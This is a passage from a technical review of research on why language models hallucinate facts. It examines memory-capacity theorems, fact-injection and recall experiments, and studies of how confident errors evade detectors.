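The first part covers questions the model has seen, and the second covers unseen questions, on which it can only guess. The function δ*(*r*) is the lowest possible error rate for a memory with *r* bits per fact.

If each question has ten possible answers, storing one answer exactly takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so 160 bits are enough for 48 facts. A memory of 160 bits can be in 2^160 different states, and 48 questions have 10^48 possible sets of answers, or about 2^159.5, so every set can have its own state. For 49 questions there are about 2^162.8 sets. Some of these sets must share a state, and a model in that state can't give the correct answers for every set that shares it.

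The general proof works the same way. However the model encodes what it read, its memory can't carry more than *B* bits about the answers. Information theory gives the number of bits per fact that a given error rate *D* requires:

log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

Here *h*(*D*) is the entropy of an event with probability *D*. The function δ* is the inverse of this formula. With ten possible answers, δ* is 90% at zero bits per fact, the same error rate as guessing, and falls to zero at 3.32 bits.

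Wang and colleagues calculate the results for 5,000 ten-way questions and a memory of 160 bits:

| Facts seen | Bits per seen fact | Lowest error on seen facts | Lowest error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

In the last row, the training data contains every fact, but the model still gets 83% of the questions wrong. With this scoring, a learner does best by remembering many facts badly. Storing 48 facts perfectly and guessing the rest would raise the error rate to 89.1%.

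Real facts are less random than these, and Wang and colleagues include a version in which each stored fact answers several questions. If each fact answers ten questions, the 500 facts shown to a 160-bit memory cover all 5,000 questions, and the lowest possible error rate falls to 65.3%. Reasoning can therefore help a model with limited memory answer more questions, but the memory limit remains.

### Fact-injection experiments

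Wang and colleagues then taught invented facts to real models. Each fact paired a random name with a digit from 0 to 9, so guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. A setting called the rank controls the adapter's size. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the wrong digit for a fact it had trained on.

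| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 28,672 | 88% | 86% | 71% |

As predicted, errors rose with the number of facts, and larger adapters could store more facts before they failed. Three larger models showed the same pattern at rank 16, with error rates between 29% and 43% on 8,192 facts.

Paraphrasing the question also raised the error rate. A version of DeepSeek-R1 that had learned 8,192 facts was wrong 33% of the time on direct questions and 57% on paraphrased ones. At 512 facts, the figures were 3.5% and 15%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model needs to store a fact more precisely to recall it when the question is reworded. The model may instead have stored the digit well enough but failed to retrieve it when the wording changed, and this experiment can't distinguish between the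 two explanations.

The error rate also fell when questions shared facts, from 45% when every question had its own fact to 9% when 8,192 questions depended on only 820 facts.

These results show that a model can fail on facts it has trained on, but they are weaker evidence that it ran out of memory. Each adapter for Qwen3-8B trained on its facts ten times, and longer training might have taught it more of them. Wang and colleagues warn that an adapter's rank is only a rough proxy for its memory and that other details of the training can change how much it holds.

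### Recognising a fact also takes memory

Even in Wang and colleagues' theoretical model, the option to decline would remove the errors. With 160 bits, the model could answer the 48 questions whose answers it had stored and say "I don't know" to the other 4,952. But it would need a record of which questions those are, and Wang and colleagues don't count that record toward the memory limit. Listing 48 questions out of 5,000 takes about 387 bits, more than twice as many as storing the answers.

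Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study how much memory this kind of recognition needs. Their model takes a plausible statement, such as that a certain 13-digit number is the ISBN of a real book, and scores its confidence from 0 to 1 that the statement is one of the facts it learned. They count every other statement as false, so the model never has to guess about truths it hasn't seen, which is the source of error in the monofact bound. An ideal model would score every learned fact 1 and everything else 0, and would decline to answer whenever the score was 0.

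Computer scientists call this task membership testing. They often use a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that accepts every item on a list but also a small fraction of other items by mistake. Let *e* be that fraction, and suppose *n* of *u* plausible statements are facts, where *u* is far larger than *n*.

Any one state of the memory accepts about *eu* statements, and it can represent a set of facts only if they are all among those statements. There are about *u*^*n*/*n*! possible sets of facts, and about (*eu*)^*n*/*n*! of them fit any one state. To cover every possible set, the memory needs at least *u*^*n*/(*eu*)^*n* states, which is (1/*e*)^*n*. In bits, this is:

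memory ≥ n · log₂(1/e)

A false-positive rate of 1% therefore requires log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits per fact. A rate of 0.1% requires about 10 bits, and a rate of one in a million requires about 20.

A low false-positive rate can still produce many errors, because there are so many false statements to accept. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the model knows nothing about, and the model checks each of the 365 dates with a false-positive rate of 1%. If its mistakes fall at random, it has a 97% chance of accepting at least one date. To reduce that chance to 1%, the model would need about 15 bits per fact.

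The model can also save memory by rejecting some true facts. With 6.6 bits per fact, rejecting 10% of the true facts would lower the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.4%. But the rate can't reach zero this way. As the number of plausible statements grows without limit, a model that accepts any facts would need unlimited memory to reject every false statement.

### Why the errors would look like knowledge

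Guo and Li's main theorem covers scores between 0 and 1 as well as simple acceptance. When facts are a tiny fraction of plausible statements, the least memory a model needs per fact is the KL divergence between its score distributions on facts and on non-facts. The filter gives every fact a score of 1 and gives a non-fact a score of 1 with probability *e*, so the divergence is log₂(1/*e*), the same as before.

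They then look for the best scores under log-loss, a standard measure for training a model to estimate probabilities. The loss is −ln *x* for a fact with score *x* and −ln(1 − *x*) for a non-fact. In the best solution for a model with too little memory, all the facts get the same score, a fraction *e* of the non-facts get exactly that score too, and every other non-fact gets zero, so no statement gets a score in between.

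Memory limits how well a model can tell facts from non-facts. If some false statements had a score of 0.4 and no fact did, the model could identify them as false by their score, and lowering it to zero would reduce the loss without requiring more memory. So the only errors left in the best solution are false statements that the model can't distinguish from facts. A stricter threshold can't reject these errors without also rejecting every fact.

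Whether the shared score is high depends on the training. If facts and non-facts have equal total weight in the loss, the best shared score is 1/(1 + *e*), which is 0.99 when the rate *e* is 1%. If there are 1,000 false statements for every fact and each statement has equal weight, then at the same 1% rate ten false statements share the score for every fact that does, and the best score is only 0.09. So the theorem guarantees that some false statements will get the same score as facts, but that score will be high only if the training puts enough weight on recognising facts.

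### Testing the theorem on strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li first trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. They gave most false strings scores near zero but gave some the same high scores as the true ones, as the theorem predicts. For the error rates they achieved, the networks used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. The results matched the theory less closely when the loss put little weight on facts, because the scores then spread out instead of gathering at one value.

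Guo and Li tested whether a pretrained model does better because it has already learned what real facts look like. They used LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-2B 10,000 facts, either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher codes. In all 12 runs, the model used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum, and real ISBNs gave no clear advantage over random numbers. Pretraining made learning faster but did not improve the trade-off between memory and error.

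Guo and Li argue that memory for facts can be scarce even in models with billions of parameters. Only a small part of a model's memory may be available for any one family of random facts, because training discourages pure memorisation and the same weights must also support language and reasoning. In their measurements, small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter, while adapters for Qwen3.5-2B stored about 0.17 bits per trainable weight at rank 4. This difference makes their argument plausible, but an adapter is a poor guide to how a full-sized model divides its memory during pretraining.

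The figure of 0.17 bits per weight also casts some doubt on the fact-injection experiments. Based on the published dimensions of Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues' rank-4 adapter had roughly 3 million trainable weights. Storing the answers to 8,192 ten-way questions takes about 27,000 bits, or 0.009 bits per weight, yet the model got 70% of them wrong. If their adapter could also hold 0.17 bits per weight, it had room for nearly 20 times as much, so the training may have failed well before the memory was full.

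A larger gap separates Guo and Li's task from ordinary use. They trained their models on strings labelled true or false to output a score. A chatbot learns mostly from unlabelled text and writes an answer instead of judging a list of candidates. The experiments support the theorem for the task it describes, but they don't show that the theorem explains the errors people see in conversation.

### Which errors each result predicts

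The monofact bound supports the conjecture most directly, because the errors it covers concern facts about which the model has no information. These errors should also be fairly easy to detect, because the model's answers should vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it was asked for Kalai's birthday.

The compression bound supports the conjecture only if "information" means what the model has stored, rather than what was in its training text. The bound does not predict how confident the model will be.

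The membership theorem fits the conjecture least well. In its best solution, the model recognises every fact it learned, and its errors are false statements that receive the same score as true ones. Any method that looks for low confidence would miss them. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy catches many of real models' errors, so real models don't behave quite like this. The theorem is a more plausible explanation for the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses. It might also help explain why Born and colleagues found almost no link between invented medical codes and the frequency of the concept, although their models wrote the codes and did not judge them.

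None of the three results tests the share reading, because that depends on what people ask. The two results about memory also give every fact equal weight, which real training does not. The training loss counts a fact each time it appears, so a model with limited memory can usually reduce its loss most by storing common facts instead of rare ones. The model would then get rare facts wrong first, even if they were in its training data. This fits the pattern of citation counts that Smith and colleagues found.

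## The view that the fact is stored but not retrieved

The theorems about memory describe an ideal learner that can use everything it has stored, but a real model may store a fact and still get a question about it wrong. If this happens often, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact. Calderon and colleagues argue that in the strongest models such failures now outnumber those caused by missing knowledge.

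### The encoding test and the knowledge test

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts that a language model extracted from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One is that the Scottish band Love and Money formed when three former members of Friends Again joined up with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before Paterson's name, and ask it to continue. A second task uses the same passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. The passages average 116 words.

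The knowledge test has four questions and no passage. Two are direct questions, which ask for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in a more conversational style. The other two are reverse questions, which ask what band Paterson formed with the three musicians. Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, and another language model marked the answers. A question's grade ignores answers that are partly right, evasive or impossible to check:

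grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage tasks, and it knows the fact if it passes all four questions. The researchers ran the questions with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. They left thinking out of the encoding test because a model might use it to work out a fact it had never stored.

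The table gives the results for six of the models as percentages of all facts. It omits the facts that a model had not encoded but answered correctly with thinking, which made up 1% or less.

| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Not encoded | Direct recall as a share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 74 |
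| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 6 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% and 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 34% and 26% of them. Most of these failures would count as hallucinations, because under 5% of replies were partial, evasive or uncheckable.

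Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily get better at recalling them. They cite the rise in facts encoded but not recalled, from 13% of the total in the smallest Gemma model to 32% in the largest. But a model that encodes more facts also has more that it can fail to recall. The last column of the table corrects for this by giving direct recall as a share of encoded facts. That share rose from 6% to 47%, so recall improved a great deal with size, at least in the Gemma family.

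### Popular and rare facts

The researchers compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. In 10 of the 13 models, the gap in recall was much larger than the gap in encoding. The three exceptions were the smaller Gemma models, which had failed to encode many of the rare facts.

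These figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro failed on about 40% of all the rare facts and 16% of the popular ones. The rate reading of the conjecture therefore holds if "information" means exposure, roughly measured by page views. It has much weaker support if "information" means storage, because the model had encoded about six in seven of the rare facts it failed to recall. The share reading fails for storage, since facts the model had not encoded made up only about 7% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures without thinking across the whole benchmark, and about 12% of GPT-5's.

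Storage may come in degrees, whereas this view assumes that a model either has a fact or doesn't. A model may store a fact it has read a few times just well enough to produce it after 100 words of the original article, but produce a fact it has read thousands of times in answer to any question about it. Wang and colleagues similarly suggested, based on their fact-injection experiments, that recalling a fact from a reworded question requires more precise storage. If so, rare facts are weakly stored, and the conjecture could still be true if "information" is treated as a matter of degree. Calderon and colleagues found that encoding stayed nearly complete in the strongest models even when a pass required a grade above 0.99. This shows that these models reliably produce the answer when given the passage, but with that much context they might do the same for a weakly stored fact.

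### The reversal curse

Earlier research found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a problem called the reversal curse. On WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models showed it. GPT-5, for instance, passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%.

When the models could choose from four options, the difference disappeared. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions but can't always produce it. But recognising an answer is weaker evidence of storage than producing it, because a model can eliminate wrong options. The reverse question about Love and Money asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one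 of the four options is Friends Again, which a model can rule out without knowing anything about Paterson.

The reversal curse also makes it harder to say what "stored" means. A model may have stored a link from the band to the bassist but not one from the bassist back to the band. In that case nothing connects the reverse question to its answer, so the model isn't failing to retrieve a stored link. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives some support to this picture. It disabled parts of a model and found that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. A model could then hold a fact in a form it can use to complete a passage but not to answer a question.

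### Does the encoding test show storage?

The gap between encoding and knowledge depends partly on the pass rules. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question about a fact, with or without the passage and independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two encoding tasks 99% of the time, but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time. The benchmark would show a large failure of recall in a model that answers equally well with and without the passage. Real results are not independent, since a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail another, so the rules have a smaller effect than in this example, but they still widen the gap. If knowing a fact required passing only the two direct questions, GPT-5 would fail on 17% of its encoded facts instead of 35%.

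The passage may also help a model guess. The instructions for choosing facts exclude answers that the passage gives away, such as "Chinese cuisine" for a sentence that has already given the Chinese name of bang bang chicken, or "South Africa" for one that places an airline in Johannesburg. But a language model applied these instructions, and it may have missed subtler clues. The passages clearly don't give the answers away to every model, since the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts. A stronger model can infer more from a clue, though, and the study reports no control that would measure this, such as passages about events too recent for the models to have read about.

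The results also don't show that models have stored nearly everything. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it in training, and they took facts from the opening paragraphs, where the more important ones tend to be. Even the least viewed fifth of these pages covers subjects notable enough for an article. They acknowledge that the facts are relatively prominent and that the findings may not carry over to other kinds of text. A model could well have never stored the birthday of a little-known researcher.

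### Thinking as an aid to recall

If a fact is in the weights, more computation before the answer might help the model retrieve it. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This is what one would expect if thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. However, the second figure is based on few facts in the best models, with only about 40 that Gemini 3 Pro had not encoded.

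Calderon and colleagues consider two other explanations. One is that thinking might only make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more often right by luck. But luck can't explain why the models trained to think also became more consistent, giving the right answer in most or all of their attempts. The Gemma models, however, which think only when a prompt tells them to reason step by step, became less consistent.

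The other possibility is that a model works out the answer. It might recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and then infer that Oasis played their first gig there. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the main explanation because each question is about a single fact and needs no chain of reasoning. But their own example shows that a model can reach a single fact by an educated guess, and such guesses would also be easier about subjects the model has stored a lot about.

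*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning lets models answer simple factual questions that they could otherwise almost never answer correctly. It identifies two mechanisms. The extra tokens give the model more computation before answering, and the related facts it writes down can prime the right answer. But a model that invents facts while reasoning is more likely to give a false final answer. Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy by favouring lines of reasoning whose factual statements were all true.

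Models may not yet use thinking well to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that, by default, they do not reason as well as they can when recalling facts. Telling them to think step by step helped, although they do not need this instruction for mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also helped models recall more.

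Thinking narrows the disadvantage of rare facts but doesn't remove it. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, which reduced the gap from 21 points to 12.5. With thinking, the model still failed to recall about 17% of the encoded rare facts and 4% of the encoded popular ones. The failure rate was therefore four times as high for rare facts, compared with 2.4 times as high without thinking.

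### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a much smaller hint than a 100-word passage, the first token of the correct answer. If the answer is "Charles Darwin", the experimenter starts the model's reply with "Charles" and lets the model finish. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. Their main results use only answers of at least two tokens, so the hint was never the whole answer.

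On three sets of English questions, the hint corrected 40% to 50% of each model's errors, except in the three weakest models, where it corrected as little as a fifth. Starting the reply with a random token made the models less accurate, and in checks on Llama 3.1, so did a plausible but wrong first token. The improvement therefore came from the correct token, not merely from starting the reply.

However, the correct token also narrows the possible answers. "Charles" rules out nearly every scientist, and a model that could not have recalled Darwin might pick him from the few who remain. The results partly support this. The hint helped more when the first token was longer, and less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. It also corrected about two thirds of the errors in which the correct token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third of those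 in which it had ranked below the top thousand.

To separate recognition from the information in the hint, Sok and colleagues compared correct starts with incorrect ones that suggested the same type of answer and had been equally probable. The models continued the correct starts more confidently. This is good evidence that they often had some information about the right answer, because merely narrowing the options should not have given the correct starts this advantage. But searching through possible first characters without using the correct answer improved accuracy little, so the finding doesn't offer an easy remedy. The models still preferred their own wrong starts.

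### Commitment failures

Researchers can also look for the right answer in a model's probabilities before it writes anything. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine instruction-tuned models, on 3,000 short questions each, by adding up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the answer. In one example, the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the model gives a total probability of about 0.5 to tokens such as "Saint" (0.24), "C" for "Cathedral" (0.13) and "St" (0.12). Greedy decoding still picks "Mos", which begins a wrong answer, because its probability of 0.31 is higher than that of any single correct token.

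Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the correct answer's first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. Such failures made up 16% of wrong answers in the smallest models and 47% in the largest Llama model. The researchers conclude that larger models more often go wrong on things they know.

However, in about 80% of these cases the model picked a correct first token and went wrong later. For example, when the answer was Adam Smith, it wrote "Adam Levine", the name of a singer. The probability of "Adam" may have come entirely from Adam Levine, so it doesn't show that the model gave Adam Smith much probability. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and base their detailed analysis on the few cases where the first token was itself wrong (see the table).

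| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong from the first token | Share of wrong answers that were wrong from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 81 | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 | 128 | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 | 114 | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 | 84 | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 | 178 | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 | 170 | 10.2% |

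These clean cases account for only 3% to 10% of wrong answers. Their share was higher in the 70B Llama model than in the 8B model, but only because the larger model made fewer errors of other kinds. The number of clean cases was slightly lower in the larger model.

The study may also have overcounted answers that went wrong after a correct first token. It marked an answer wrong if it contained none of the accepted names, so it may have rejected some correct answers in an unlisted form. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) shows that such effects can be large. It examined 300 questions that a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards, judged by exact match with the reference answer. In 77% of cases, the answer had the wrong format or length rather than a wrong fact. Putting four example questions and answers in the prompt recovered 90% of the lost answers.

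Yeom and colleagues also compared their clean cases with correct answers that had at least 0.2 probability on the right first tokens. In one Qwen model, the most probable correct token averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the successes. They take this as evidence that the model had the answer in both groups and failed when its probability was too spread out. But most of this difference follows from the definition of a failure. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so when it picks a wrong one, no correct token can have a probability above 0.5.

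In the clean cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with model size from about 0.3 to between 0.49 and 0.57 in instruction-tuned models, but stayed near 0.3 in models that were only pretrained. Instruction tuning seems to make large models put more probability on their top choice, even when it is wrong. In these models, the correct answer's probability was usually already concentrated on one token, but a wrong token had more. This suggests that the errors come from a competing answer rather than from trouble finding the right one.

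### Errors on facts the model can recall

A correct answer is the clearest evidence that a model can reach a fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were correct and as unknown if none was, and set aside the few questions in between. Then they asked about the known facts again with different prompts. Some were odd, such as one that cast the model as a weak student who only needed to pass a test, but others were ordinary requests for accurate answers.

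The models now gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when prompted to be truthful and accurate, it named the Arctic fox.

The name HACK stands for hallucinations along certainty and knowledge axes, and the two axes give four categories:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
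|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Simhi and colleagues tested the knowledge axis with steering, which changes a model's internal values while it answers. They calculated the average difference between these values for correct and incorrect answers, then added it to the model's values as it tried again. Steering supplies no facts about the question, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. It corrected up to 22% of errors on known facts and under 8% of errors on unknown ones.

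This supports the distinction, but less strongly than it seems. When the model gets a known fact wrong, the right answer is probably its second most likely answer, so almost any disturbance would correct these errors more often than errors on unknown facts. Steering also left most errors on known facts uncorrected.

To measure certainty, the researchers used the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. They set the cutoff for each at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. These high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than other errors on known facts, so they aren't just noise. They are a problem for any method that treats low certainty as the sign of missing knowledge,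 because they occur with high certainty and on facts the model knows.

Errors on known facts were still a small part of the total. Llama 3.1 8B knew 66% of the TriviaQA questions and got about 5% of those wrong under realistic prompts, which is 3.4% of all questions. Another 31% were unknown. If it also got those wrong under the new prompts, errors on known facts made up about a tenth of its errors. The same calculation for all three models and both sets of questions gives 4% to 10%. By contrast, GPT-5.2 had encoded about 72% of the WikiProfile facts that it failed on even with thinking. The models differ in strength, but the studies also use different standards for what a model knows. Simhi and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model has reliably answered an ordinary question about it. By that standard, many of the facts that WikiProfile classes as encoded but not retrieved would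 be unknown.

### Errors that rephrasing corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a looser standard. They re-asked questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt gave the right answer, they treated the knowledge as accessible and called the error a semantic illusion. If every attempt was confidently wrong, they called the error a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for almost the opposite, wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next.

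With about ten rewordings per question, 62% of the wrong answers were ones that rephrasing could correct. This is compatible with the results of Calderon and colleagues, who found no significant effect in 104 comparisons between different wordings, because they compared overall success. If two wordings succeed on the same number of facts but not the same facts, their totals match even though rephrasing corrects many individual errors.

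Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not make the correct answer more probable on average, so the rewordings probably contained no hints. Lucky guesses are harder to rule out because, as with the SliCK grades, every extra attempt gives a model another chance to guess correctly. Depending on the model, the typical question in the correctable group got a right answer on only 13% to 17% of 30 rewordings. Some of the 62% may therefore be facts the models never stored.

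The errors that no rewording corrected are easier to interpret. They made up 36% of the total, which Kim and colleagues treat as an upper limit on the knowledge that prompting can't reach, because further rewordings could only lower it. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the model expressed uncertainty at least once on most of these errors (32% of the total) and stayed confidently wrong throughout on the other 4%.

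## The view that stronger associations crowd out the right answer

When a model fails to produce a fact it has stored, it usually gives another answer. That answer may have a stronger link to the subject, as Chicago does in the example of Obama's birthplace. An error like this seems to contradict the conjecture.

### Cutting the model off from the name

Cheang and colleagues designed a test to separate such errors from plain guesses. In their hypothetical example of a guess, a model has no information about a Brenda Johnston but generates the statement that she was born in Portland. In their contrasting example, a model uses the link between Obama and Chicago to generate the statement that he studied there. They treat this statement as correct, but it is also false, because Obama taught law in Chicago and earned his degrees in New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

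The test relies on attention, the operation that carries information from one token's position to later ones. Earlier research suggests that when a model recalls a fact, its early layers gather information about a name at the name's position, its middle layers carry this information to the last token of the prompt, and its upper layers pick out the answer. Cheang and colleagues blocked the transfer in the middle layers and measured how much the predictions changed. If the model would answer "Portland" whatever the name, blocking the transfer should make little difference.

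They measured the change with Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, M, and gives the same result in either order:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Suppose there are three possible answers. If blocking the name moves their probabilities from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the JS divergence is 0.28 bits. If it moves them from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.35, 0.35), the divergence is less than 0.01 bits. The researchers called an error *associated* if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

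| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Total | 12,293 | 12,293 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. The prompts covered only a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the example of Obama's birthplace was not tested.

The cutoff is strict because it is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers, perhaps about half, must fall below that average. An error that depended on the subject as much as a typical correct answer does could easily fall below it too and be counted as unassociated. The figures of 16% and 14% are therefore probably too low.

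### Popular subjects and the two readings

Cheang and colleagues also sorted LLaMA's errors about the least and most popular subjects in this way.

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

The rate reading is true of errors as a whole but not of associated errors, which are about 14 times as common for the most popular subjects. Accuracy improves only because unassociated errors become less common.

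The table also suggests that popularity helps mainly by giving the model something to base an answer on. If we set the unassociated errors aside, about one in six of the remaining answers is wrong in the lowest popularity group (1 out of 6) and about one in five in the highest (14 out of 66). The first figure is very rough because the percentages are rounded, but the results show no sign that answers based on the subject become more reliable as the subject becomes more popular.

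The last column matters most for the share reading. Even if people asked only about the most popular subjects, 71% of the errors would be unassociated. But that figure depends on the cutoff. If the true number of associated errors were twice as high, they would make up 58% of the errors in that group.

Associated errors also don't show that the model had much information about the *fact*, since popular subjects can have poorly documented facts. If a model gives another relative's name for a politician's mother, the blocking test may class the error as associated even if the training data contained almost nothing about the mother. These errors count against the conjecture only if "information" means information about the subject.

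### Why detectors miss associated errors

Cheang and colleagues tested several ways of detecting errors and measured their performance by AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. The table gives the results for LLaMA.

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
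|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the subject's tokens | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The probability a model assigns to its answer helps detect unassociated errors but is no better than chance at detecting associated ones. The researchers conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

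Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. A confident prediction that depends on the name can change a great deal when the name is removed, so the cutoff probably selects confident errors. They acknowledge a related problem, that associated errors and correct answers should look alike under attention blocking because the labels are based on it. As a separate check, they corrupted the model's internal representations of the subject and of the last token. Corrupting either one affected associated errors much as it affected correct answers.

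The similarity also makes it hard to teach a model when to decline. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training on associated errors, it refused only 33%.

To create confident errors on purpose, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and made a surname determine details such as birth city with a chosen probability. Some hallucination detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but most of them failed at a probability of 0.9. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, were no better at recalling facts or at declining questions about people they had never read about.

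At a probability of 0.9, guessing from the surname is right at least 90% of the time, so a calibrated model should be confident. The errors are the exceptions to the rule, and the model's confidence can't distinguish these people from the rest, so detection should fail. These errors fit the conjecture, because they concern people about whom the training data contains nothing. They contradict only the further assumption that a model without information will have low confidence.

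Wang and colleagues also tested existing models, including GPT-5, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured association by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's entities and the model's answer by the number that mention either. The models were more confident and more consistent when this overlap was high. This may be partly because high-overlap answers are more often right. But in two open models, error detection also got worse as the overlap increased, and most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

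### When the model ignores the subject

The rival answer may also be unrelated to the subject. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, study prompts that share most of their words but need different answers. If the training text often contains "Happy New Year" and only occasionally "Happy Groundhog Day", a model may overlook "Groundhog" and complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". In a more realistic example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un.

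Their law relates these errors to the relative popularity of the two facts:

R = α log(P / P_c)

P is the number of training statements of the popular fact divided by the number for the rarer one. R is the rate at which the model wrongly gives the popular answer to the rarer prompt, divided by the rate at which it correctly gives that answer to the popular prompt. The constants α and P_c are fitted to the data. Every doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so a change from 2:1 to 4:1 raises R as much as a change from 50:1 to 100:1. The formula can't hold at the extremes, because it makes R negative when P is below P_c and lets R rise without limit as P grows.

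Zhang and colleagues fit similar formulas for model size and for the length of the prompt relative to the words that distinguish it, and errors increased with both. In the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one of the seven words, "singer", rules out Kim.

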